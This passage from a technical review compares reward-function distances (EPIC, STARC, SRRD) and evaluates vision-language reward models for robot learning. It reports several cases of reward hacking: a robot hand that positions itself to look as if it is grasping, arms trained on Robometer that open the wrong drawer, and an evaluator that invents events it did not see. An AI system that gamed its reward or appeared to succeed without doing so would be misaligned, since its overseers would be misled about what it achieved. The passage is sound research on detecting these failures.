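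J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where J₁ is the expected return under the true reward R₁. Unlike EPIC's original bound, this also covers policies that are not optimal for either reward, which matters because reinforcement learning rarely finds the optimum.

There is a proof that EPIC is unsound under all dynamics, and it extends to a class of similar distances. EPIC's bound is proportional to the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return.

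Two reward functions can have a small EPIC distance even when the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Suppose a kitchen lamp goes on or off at random at every step, whatever the robot does, and both rewards give 10 points when it is on and −10 when it is off. R₁ adds a point for a clean dish, and R₂ subtracts one. The lamp's contribution averages zero under every policy, so the best policy for R₂ is the worst for R₁. But the lamp accounts for most of the variation in both rewards, so if all states have equal weight, their correlation is 0.995 and the EPIC distance is only 0.05. If the lamp is worth 1,000 points instead of 10, the distance falls to 0.0005. EPIC's original bound still holds, because the size of the reward grows as fast as the distance shrinks, but it is too loose to rule out the worst possible policy.

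STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes such terms. Besides shaping, it removes any change to the rewards for an action's possible outcomes that leaves their average the same. One way to do both is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)],

where S′ follows the environment's real dynamics and V(s) is the expected return from s under any fixed policy, such as random choice. The result is how much better action a is than that policy's average behavior in s. The lamp drops out because the formula averages over the next state. STARC then divides each result by its size, so that scale does not matter, and measures how far apart the two are. If both steps use ordinary Euclidean length, the largest possible distance is 2, and that is the distance between R₁ and R₂.

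Every STARC distance is sound. It is also complete, which means that a large distance guarantees a large loss for some pair of policies. If W is the worst loss that R₂ could cause, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, there are positive constants L and U with

L · d(R₁, R₂) ≤ W ≤ U · d(R₁, R₂).

A geometric picture explains why both bounds are possible. A policy's return is the sum, over all transitions, of the transition's reward times how often the policy makes it (with later steps discounted). Each policy is therefore a point in a space of frequencies, and a reward is a direction in which the return rises. STARC ignores the dimensions along which policies cannot differ and in effect measures the angle between two rewards' directions. If the angle is zero, the rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both bounds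 is within constant factors of a STARC distance.

These constants depend on the environment, and the proofs mostly show that they exist without giving their values. A STARC distance of 0.1 therefore does not correspond to any particular loss. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same Euclidean measure. The improvement is moderate, and regret was measured under the same dynamics that STARC used.

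In large environments, the distance is hard to estimate. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a randomly shaped copy. The correct distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. This order is as expected, but the shaped copy could not have been recognized as equivalent from its score alone. Skalse and colleagues suspect that the estimate adds up absolute values, so that noise can only increase it.

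### One environment or all of them

STARC gets its tighter bounds by using the dynamics, so a distance that is small under one set of dynamics can be large under another. In the example with two exits, the advantage reward is a fixed penalty for going left. Under the original dynamics, it differs from the goal reward only in ways that STARC removes, so the STARC distance between them is 0. After the exits swap, the two rewards favor opposite exits. Policies differ only in which exit they choose, so the STARC distance rises to its maximum of 2. The EPIC distance is about 0.6 both before and after the swap, if all transitions have equal weight.

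EPIC can thus flag a reward that fails in other environments without anyone specifying how the environment will change. But it also counts differences that never matter in the current environment. Gleave and colleagues show that this is unavoidable, using an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. All policies there have the same return, so no reward can cause any regret. A distance that ignores the dynamics therefore cannot have a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment.

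Skalse and colleagues do not consider the dependence on dynamics a serious limitation, because developers who want to evaluate a reward in a new environment can use that environment's dynamics, and only need to be able to sample from them. This works if developers plan to move a robot to a known kitchen, but not if they don't know which kitchen it will work in or don't notice that the kitchen has changed.

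The same dependence affects spurious cues. Suppose a machine washes the dishes and moves each clean one to a rack that the robot cannot reach. No dirty dish can get onto the rack, so rewards for washing and racking are identical on everything that can happen, and their STARC distance is correctly 0. If the robot can reach the rack, the distance is above zero, and a robot trained on the racking reward may leave the dishes dirty.

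### Data with missing transitions

Developers sometimes have only a table of recorded transitions and their rewards, without a reward function they can query for other transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that such a table may cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs of states. A grid of 100 cells has 10,000 pairs of starting and ending cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 different transitions.

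The usual estimate of EPIC's canonical form sums the rewards of the available transitions and divides by the number there would be with full coverage. When many transitions are missing, the averages are wrong and shaping no longer cancels. In a test with eight states and random potentials of up to 20, every canonical reward should have been 0. Over 1,000 simulations, their standard deviation was 0 with full coverage, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

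Their distance, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds four terms to the canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ and S₂ are states that follow s′ and s, respectively. S₃ is the set of all starting states in the data, and S₄ is the set of states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. All the averages except the last two use transitions that follow the dynamics, so recorded data is likely to contain them. The last two also require pairs of states, such as S₃ and S₆, that may never occur together, but some of these pairs overlap with those in the other terms. The additional terms cancel the potentials that the shorter formula would leave behind.

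Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the leftover shaping, as a share of the largest value the canonical reward could take. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the limit is M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. SRRD has a lower limit than DARD in this theorem only because its leftover shaping is divided by a larger maximum. That maximum is Z times the number of terms in the canonical reward, which is eight for SRRD and four for the others. Before this division, the limit is 8M/3 for both SRRD and DARD, and 4M for EPIC.

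The experiments are better evidence. On grids of 400 cells, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from a reward with samples from a shaped copy of it. SRRD needed less coverage than DARD or EPIC to approach the correct distance of 0. When agents could move only to adjacent cells, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation. But all these pairs were equivalent, so a distance that was small for every pair would also have done well.

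To guard against this, Nyanhongo and colleagues also tested whether the distances can tell agents apart. They obtained rewards for different agents in seven settings, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records, and used a new reward's nearest neighbors to predict which agent it came from. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of 28 combinations of setting and type of reward. In the grid with hand-written rewards, for example, it was right 75.8% of the time, against 70.0% for DARD and 69.3% for EPIC. Neither experiment tested whether a small SRRD distance goes with a small loss of true reward, so the results don't show whether SRRD can predict how a policy will perform.

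SRRD and DARD require the same order of computation. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their comparison because it needs an estimate of V, which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. SRRD needs little data, but it cannot distinguish reward functions that agree throughout that data. For example, the rewards for washing and racking agree on every transition in the original kitchen recordings, so their SRRD distance is 0.

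### The choice of coverage distribution

Gleave and colleagues built a reward to exploit this weakness. Their Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere in the maze except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on it scored −30.4 in the training maze. Random exploration rarely reaches the spot, and the EPIC distance computed from random actions was 0.017, smaller than for any of the learned rewards. With expert coverage, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397 only with the mixture, in which an agent gets around the wall like an expert and then wanders.

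They recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions, and note that any method that only queries a reward, including training a policy on it, can reveal errors only on the transitions it tries. In a maze, a mixture of expert and random movement reaches most places, but for a robot arm with many joints, or a language model, random actions hardly ever produce the skilled but unwanted behavior that optimization finds.

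In the robot experiments of Tien and colleagues, the choice of states also determined which reward network looked better under EPIC. The kitchen example shows how much the distance can change. On recordings with one exception in a hundred, the washing and racking rewards are 0.1 apart. Suppose that after a robot has trained on the racking reward for a while, half of its steps end with a dirty dish on the rack, a quarter with a clean dish on the rack and a quarter with a dirty dish in the sink. On these transitions, the same two rewards are 0.58 apart. To measure the larger distance before deployment, developers have to know which transitions optimization will make common. They usually find out by training the policy, which EPIC was supposed to make unnecessary.

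## Visual reward models for robots and the cues they follow

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated agents on rewards learned from people's choices between short video clips. According to OpenAI, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. In a flat picture, a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it, so people chose these clips and the reward model learned to score them highly. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

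A reward model that takes only video as input has the same difficulty, because it has to judge from appearance whether a drawer is open or a dish is clean. Most such models now start from a vision-language model (VLM) trained on large collections of images and text. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 ways of getting rewards for robots from pretrained models and tests 27 evaluators on videos chosen to separate success from the cues that usually accompany it.

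### From pictures to rewards

The simplest method needs no robot data at all. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, turns an image into a list of numbers u and a text into a list v, and training brings u and v close together when the text describes the image. VLM-RM uses the match between the camera image and a description of the task as the reward. The usual measure is the cosine similarity,

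r = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

This method rewards the robot for producing a scene that resembles the description. If the description is "a clean dish on a drying rack", a dirty dish on the rack could score almost as well as a clean one, because a similarity computed over the whole image tends to average out small differences.

VIP and LIV, trained on videos of people, compare the scene with a goal instead. The distance ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ between the representations of the current image o and the goal image g measures how much is left to do, and the robot can earn reward for each step that reduces it. LIV also accepts goals in words. The robot can earn reward for making the scene resemble the goal picture without finishing the task, since a toy held just above a towel looks much like a toy lying on it. Liang and colleagues point out that a robot can also lose reward for a necessary step, such as backing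 away from an object to get a better grip, because the step takes it further from the goal picture.

GVL prompts a general VLM to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each frame of a video. If the frames were in order, the VLM could just answer with rising numbers, so GVL shuffles them, marks the starting frame as 0%, and puts the answers back in order afterwards. However, the content of the shuffled frames can still reveal their order. In most videos of a robot putting a book on a shelf, the arm is near the table early on and near the shelf later, so a VLM can order the frames by the arm's position without checking what happened to the book.

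Robometer is a single model that predicts the progress in each frame, whether the task has succeeded, and which of two attempts is better. Its training data include more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms, including failed and clumsy attempts. The labels come from elapsed time, outcomes and automatically generated preferences. Elapsed time is easy to get because every video has it, but using it as a label means that a frame halfway through a successful demonstration counts as 50% progress, even if the robot has only moved its arm around by then.

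Some methods, such as ReWiND, add reversed videos to the training data to teach the reward model to lower its score as well as raise it. But Liang and colleagues note that real setbacks unfold forward in time. A cup being dropped, for example, does not look like a reversed video of a cup being lifted.

### RoboReward and the errors of a frontier model

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a reward model trained on them sees few failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) create failures from successful demonstrations. They keep the video but change the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short, so that the robot stops partway through the task. Each example gets a grade from 1 (no success)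 to 5 (perfect completion), and another VLM rejects examples whose grade does not fit. They add RoboArena, a collection of real robot trials with natural failures and human scores, to these examples.

They trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 of these examples. On 2,831 other examples, whose grades a person had checked, the larger model's grade was off by 0.665 on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 Google DeepMind model for robotics, by 0.906.

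Training on the manufactured failures reduced the smaller model's average error from 1.450 to 0.845 over the whole benchmark, but made little difference on the RoboArena part (0.806 with them, 0.797 without). The rest of the benchmark contains failures made by the same procedure as those in the training data, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to recognize the kind of failure that procedure produces.

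Each way of making failure examples leaves a shortcut the model can learn. Changing the instruction forces the model to use it, because the correct grade for the same video now depends on the instruction. But the new instruction often names another object or task, so the model can detect the mismatch without learning to notice smaller errors, such as putting the right object in the wrong place. Cutting videos short teaches the model to give unfinished motion a low grade, but not that a finished motion can fail, so an attempt that goes through all the usual movements without any effect still resembles a success.

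Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with reinforcement learning on two tasks. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials for each source of reward.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In three examples, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave robot attempts the wrong score. In one, the arm slumped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer but scored 2. In the third, the robot scored 5 although it was still holding the toy monkey above the towel at the end. A policy that already earns the maximum score for holding the toy over the towel gets no extra reward for releasing it.

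When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe these videos, it correctly identified the furniture, the cans in the background and the toy. But for the closed drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and a pull that never happened. For the opened drawer, its description ended with the gripper "appearing ready to grasp". For the monkey, it added the missing placement. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence. This explanation fits the three errors only loosely, since a typical story would have ended with the drawer open. The descriptions also came from a separate request, so they may not reflect how the model arrived at its grades.

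They also conclude that a reward model's accuracy on held-out data predicts how well policies trained on it will do. The correlation was 0.83 in three simulated tasks, but the comparison used one reward model at different stages of training, plus the untrained model it started from. This shows that a bad reward model leads to worse policies than a fairly good one. It does not contradict Tien and colleagues, whose rewards ranked more than 90% of test pairs correctly and still produced a spinning arm.

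### Videos in which the cue and the goal separate

An ordinary test set contains few cases in which a robot makes the right movements but fails. Liang and colleagues therefore built RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots. The videos show learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, so the failures are natural. Most attempts were filmed by several cameras, and some videos are counted again under a narrower instruction, so there are far fewer separate attempts than videos. Based on the fractions in the paper, there must be under 220.

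For each task, the researchers listed the conditions that earn credit. VLMs proposed the moments when a condition was met or lost, and annotators checked these against the video. A program then turned the events into a score over time that falls when the robot loses progress. If a robot puts two books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, its score returns to zero.

Three groups of videos, which the paper calls contrast suites, separate success from a cue:

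- Action and effect: the robot wipes the table with an empty gripper, or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
- Constraints: the robot picks up, carries and releases an object correctly, but it is the wrong object or the wrong destination, or a required step is missing.
- Persistence: the robot achieves the goal and then loses it.

A fourth suite covers camera views that do not show the decisive moment. The 27 evaluators are 19 specialized reward models (including Robometer and the smaller RoboReward model), seven general VLMs, and one model that chooses between fixed answers.

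### Judging whole attempts

Most of the positive results concern the score at the end of a video. In 28 tasks, some attempts got further than others. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of these tasks, and Flora-Rewarder, a 27-billion-parameter VLM fine-tuned for robots, did so in 75%. Picking an attempt at random would have been right in 44%.

Final scores are also useful for choosing which recordings to train on. When the researchers kept the top tenth of attempts by Robometer's score, all of them were full successes, compared with 93% using RoboReward's scores and 47% in a random selection.

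Evaluators differed more on the 34 failed attempts in the action and constraint suites. Liang and colleagues measured what share of these each evaluator scored at least as high as the median full success on the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B, two other specialized models. With so few attempts, the differences among the best evaluators amount to one or two videos.

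The policies in these videos had not been trained against the evaluators, so the results show how well final scores sort ordinary attempts. They don't show what happens once a policy searches for high scores. (Luo and colleagues, who did optimize a robot policy against Robometer, found that success and wrong-object failures can rise together.)

### Following an attempt as it happens

Reinforcement learning is faster when the reward arrives during an attempt and not only at its end. This requires an evaluator that can detect both progress and setbacks. Liang and colleagues compared scores one second apart and checked whether each evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the true score. The true score changed over 17,381 of these one-second intervals, and in 1,702 of those (9.8%) it fell.

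Simple accuracy would be a poor measure, because an evaluator that always predicts a rise is right 90.2% of the time. They therefore computed a separate score for rises and for falls. For falls, precision P is the share of predicted falls that really happened, recall R is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls. Always predicting a rise gives an F1 of 2 × 0.902 × 1 / 1.902 = 0.949 for rises and 0 for falls, so its Macro-F1 is 0.474. The table compares this with selected evaluators that use one camera. "Pairs" means a VLM saw only the two frames it had to compare, and "whole video" means it saw all the frames in order. The last column gives the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful attempts.

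| Evaluator | Precision, falls | Recall, falls | F1, falls | Macro-F1 | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock alone, no video | – | 0 | 0 | 0.474 | 1.000 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.241 | 0.807 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 0.554 | 0.832 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.167 | 0.422 | 0.240 | 0.528 | 0.788 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 | 0.541 | 0.915 |
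| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 | 0.596 | 0.695 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.632 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 0.553 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 | 0.624 | 0.929 |

None of the models tracks setbacks reliably. RoboReward's score stayed the same in 73% of the steps because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes, though it was designed to grade finished attempts, not individual steps. Scores from most of the other specialized models fluctuated too much, and the median model among them predicted a setback in a quarter of the steps in which the robot was making progress. VLMs that saw the whole video were usually right when they predicted a setback, but they missed at least three-quarters of the real ones. Model size made little difference, as moving to the larger version within a family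 changed Macro-F1 by at most 0.027.

The suite of videos with broken constraints was the hardest. On those videos, 19 of 26 evaluators had a lower Macro-F1 than a baseline that always predicts a rise. But 21 of the 26 also scored below this baseline on videos of clean successes, where almost every predicted fall is a false alarm. An evaluator can therefore do worse than the baseline because its scores fluctuate too much or because it fails to account for the instruction.

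General VLMs detected dropped objects better than wrong placements. After the robot dropped or failed to release an object, every general VLM predicted a decline in progress more often than usual, by 10 to 36 percentage points. After it put an object in the wrong place, none exceeded its usual rate by more than 4 points. In one video, the robot dropped a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5's score kept rising to full completion. A wrong placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction, whereas a dropped object looks like a setback in any task. Robometer did better on wrong placements, predicting a decline 19 points more often than usual, though no specialized model caught more than half of them.

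Evaluators made similar errors when a robot's movements had no effect. In a video from the first suite, a robot made the motions of watering a plant but did not water it. Six of nine evaluators kept or raised their score after the failed attempt.

Some models responded more clearly to lost achievements. Robometer detected 55% of them, compared with a usual rate of about 15%, and a version of Robo-Dopamine that compares the scene before and after a change detected 68%. But VLAC-Cut detected only 15%, despite having the best F1 for falls among specialized single-camera models, and RoboReward detected none. All these cases come from seven attempts. In one, a robot reshelving books knocked the shelf over, and VLAC-Cut's final score was higher than its score before the accident.

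### Why correlation with elapsed time misleads

Researchers often test progress scores by correlating them with elapsed time. The clock in the table gets a perfect 1.000 on this test without using the video. It would give every attempt the same final score regardless of quality, and its score never drops, even after a setback.

Suppose a robot puts a dish on a rack in four seconds and knocks it off in the fifth, so that its true progress, measured every second from the start, is 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 and 0. A perfect evaluator's score would have a correlation of only 0.33 with time, while a score that simply counted seconds would have a correlation of 1. Researchers avoid this problem by using only successful attempts, in which progress and time mostly rise together. But on those attempts, a high correlation doesn't show whether the evaluator is tracking the task or just elapsed time.

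RoboReward has one of the highest correlations with time among the specialized models and the lowest F1 for falls. Liang and colleagues compared all 153 pairs of specialized models, and in 52 of them the model with the higher correlation was worse at detecting falls. Correlation with time therefore only weakly predicts how well a model detects falls.

To see what the scores follow, they took the 131 attempts in which the robot lost ground or did not finish, and correlated each evaluator's score with both time and true progress. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated more strongly with time than with progress in most of these attempts. Robometer followed time more closely in 75% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol in 39%. However, the median gap between the two correlations was within 0.05 for every evaluator, so this shows a tendency to follow time rather than complete dependence on it.

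Developers should choose a test based on how they will use the reward. Picking the best of several recordings only requires ranking them correctly by their final scores, which the strongest evaluators mostly do. Reinforcement learning on second-by-second scores requires a much more reliable reward, because the policy will learn whatever motion raises the score.

### FLORA: rewards from the movement of objects

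If visual cues cause the errors, one remedy is to remove most of the picture before learning the reward. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, do this with FLORA, which learns a reward from five demonstrations. (Despite the similar name, it works quite differently from Flora-Rewarder.)

In FLORA, a person or a detector first marks the relevant objects in one picture, such as the gripper, the lid and the box. A vision model then finds the same objects in every new video, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. FLORA expresses these positions relative to the objects, so the box's location and color don't matter.

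A language model, GPT-4.1, then writes a short program φ that calculates progress from these movements, for example from the distance between gripper and lid. A separate optimizer adjusts the numbers in the program, such as thresholds and weights, on three of the demonstrations. GPT-4.1 revises each program based on how well it does on those three and on the other two. A program does well if it identifies the current stage of the task, its score rises over time, and the resulting reward is rarely negative. FLORA thus trains on correlation with time, but a short program about distances has fewer ways to produce that correlation than a neural network does.

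The robot doesn't receive φ as its reward. It receives

R′ = R + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m),

where R is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The terms in φ are potential shaping. The number m records the highest level of progress the robot has reached so far, and Ψ(m) adds up a bonus for each level. Since m never falls, the robot keeps credit for lifting an object even if it drops it later.

Xu and colleagues prove that this leaves the optimal policy under R unchanged for any φ, including one that follows a spurious cue. A bad φ can therefore slow learning down but can't change the goal. They also claim that the method eliminates reward hacking by construction, but the theorem doesn't protect against errors in R itself. On the real robot, a classifier supplied the success signal. If the classifier accepts a lid that only looks open, making the lid look open remains optimal.

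The proof also concerns rewards summed over infinitely many steps. If an attempt stops after N steps, a term γᴺΨ(m) remains unless the designer resets the potential to zero at the end. This term helps with learning, but it also changes the robot's total reward, which is why a robot that lifted and dropped an object gets a higher total than one that never touched it.

For each of eight simulated tasks, the researchers mixed ten successes, ten partial successes and ten random attempts, and correlated FLORA's ranking of them with the ranking by the simulator's reward. They repeated this after moving the objects and gripper by 40 cm, turning the camera by 30 degrees, or changing the objects' color and size. The table compares FLORA with versions of ReWiND and LIV that were also trained on the demonstrations.

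| Condition | FLORA | ReWiND | LIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Objects moved | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Camera turned | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Color and size changed | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

FLORA was best in every condition, but its ranking got worse with each change, and it lost more than the other two when the objects moved or changed. Its advantage after a change comes largely from having started higher, so these results are weaker evidence of invariance than the averages suggest.

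The results on a real robot arm are stronger. Xu and colleagues learned a reward for opening one box, then used it to train new policies for 30 minutes each in changed settings. Out of 20 trials in each setting, the robot succeeded in 20 and 19 with the box in two new positions, 15 with the camera turned by nearly 45 degrees, and 18 and 17 with two new boxes. Policies trained with ReWiND's reward succeeded in 10, 0, 2, 0 and 0 trials, in the same order, and those trained with the success signal alone never succeeded.

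Another experiment separates the effect of the input from that of the program. A neural network trained on the same movements with the same objective produced scores that correlated more strongly with time than the program's did (0.99 versus 0.97), but it ranked attempts less accurately (0.60 versus 0.80). Overfitting to images cannot explain the worse ranking, because the network received none. It learned from five successes that the score should keep rising, which was enough to make its scores for failures unreliable.

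FLORA depends on varied demonstrations. In a lever-pulling task, shrinking the area covered by the demonstrations to an eighth of the full range reduced the ranking score for moved objects from 0.92 to 0.17, but made no difference for objects in their original positions. Using five noisy demonstrations reduced the score to 0.13, while using three noisy and two clean ones did no harm. The method also assumes that progress never has to reverse, so when a robot has to pull a jammed peg partway out of its hole, the reward counts this as a setback. Hidden objects can also make the signal unreliable.

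A reward function that ignores appearance cannot measure progress toward a goal defined by appearance. FLORA keeps the positions of points on a dish and discards its color and texture, so the program receives the same input for a dirty dish and a clean one in the same place. The program could guide a robot toward the drying rack, but the success classifier would have to determine whether the dish was clean.

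## A robot arm trained to open one drawer that opens another

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on videos of policies that had not trained on its scores. In *CriticHack*, a preprint from October 2026, Luo and colleagues used Robometer to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The arm got better at opening the middle drawer, but it also opened the upper drawer more often. Luo and colleagues call this a wrong-object failure, because the robot performs the requested action on an object not named in the instruction.

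### The tasks and the rewards

In the drawer task, the upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt is a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer ends more than 20 mm further open than it started. All other failures are plain failures, and in most of them the robot makes little progress. In the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, lies nearby, and stacking the decoy is a wrong-object failure.

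The arm's controller is a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short sequence of movements. It had already learned from demonstrations when Luo and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction, and that estimate was the reward. Robometer's weights did not change during this training.

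For the control, they trained the same starting policy in the same way but took the reward from the simulator. This reward was the distance the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. They also classified the attempts using the simulator's record of each drawer's position, which Robometer never received.

### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the average change in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per policy.

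| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Luo and colleagues later added three runs with Robometer and three with the control. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in all eight Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in the eight control runs. If the reward made no difference, the results of the two groups would not overlap about once in 6,400 times.

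Robometer's 10.0-point gain in success over the eight runs is also less impressive than it looks, because in about half of the additional successes the robot opened the upper drawer as well, compared with about a quarter in the control runs.

Robometer's published reward recipe penalizes the robot for every time step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes, and they passed it earlier on average. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore receive more reward than opening the right one.

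In a second drawer layout, the additional wrong-object failures came mostly from attempts that had been plain failures. The starting policy had already trained on learned rewards, including Robometer's. Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after five further Robometer runs. Of the attempts that had been plain failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The further training mostly turned plain failures into outcomes that scored higher, whether or not the arm had done the requested task.

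They also ran policies from the first layout on a real Franka Research 3 arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. The policies received no further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and the trained policies come from three runs per reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
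| Trained on the simulator's reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer, the real robot opened the wrong drawer more often than it succeeded. The gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the gap uncertain.

### What one accuracy score hides

Before training a policy on a reward model, developers usually check that it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

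On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, it was 0.539, hardly better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average,

A = λA_W + (1 − λ)A_N,

where A_W compares successes with wrong-object failures, A_N compares them with plain failures, and λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 were of this kind, so λ is 0.17. A_N was 0.914, and 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 gives 0.850. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

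Robometer came closer to this extreme in the second layout. Across all attempts in that study, before and after training, its overall AUROC was 0.813 but its A_W was 0.372, so wrong-object failures usually scored higher than successes.

Other success detectors are also evaluated with overall scores. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes one that counts dropped objects, wrong placements, unfinished attempts and wrong tasks all as failures. Its AUROC was 0.993 on new recordings from a type of robot in its training data and 0.890 in unfamiliar settings. A detector could reach 0.890 while scoring every wrong-object failure above every success, as long as these made up no more than 11% of the failures. There is no evidence that RoboJev's detector does this, but the overall score doesn't rule it out. Chen has released the individual predictions, so readers could check by sorting the failures by type.

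Luo and colleagues had Robometer score the same videos under different instructions, and traced its mistake to how it handles them. Attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.68 under "open the middle drawer" and 0.75 under "open the top drawer". Wrong-object failures, in which the top drawer opened, averaged 0.62 and 0.60 under the same two instructions. Under "pick up the cup", both kinds scored below 0.02. Robometer's score depends on whether the task is to open a drawer, but hardly on which drawer the instruction names, so in these videos any opening drawer is a spurious cue for success.

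RoboReward-8B made the same mistake when the instruction was changed. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives another example, chosen to show the advantages of a rival model. A robot told to put an onion in a pot left the onion on the table and moved an egg to the pot instead. The two RoboReward models scored this attempt 4 and 5 out of 5. Liang and colleagues note that a success detector can reject only the kinds of failure its training examples cover. To reject an attempt that uses the wrong object, it needs examples of that mistake or some way to connect the instruction to particular objects in the scene.

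### Why the success rate rises too

Developers also watch the success rate during training, and here it rose. The reason follows from the introduction's first-order rule, which compares an outcome's mean reward with the mean of all attempts. Robometer's mean score on the starting policy's attempts was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for plain failures. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the share of successes by roughly 1 + 0.32/β and the share of wrong-object failures by roughly 1 + 0.29/β. Both shares therefore grow at almost the same rate, while the share of plain failures shrinks.

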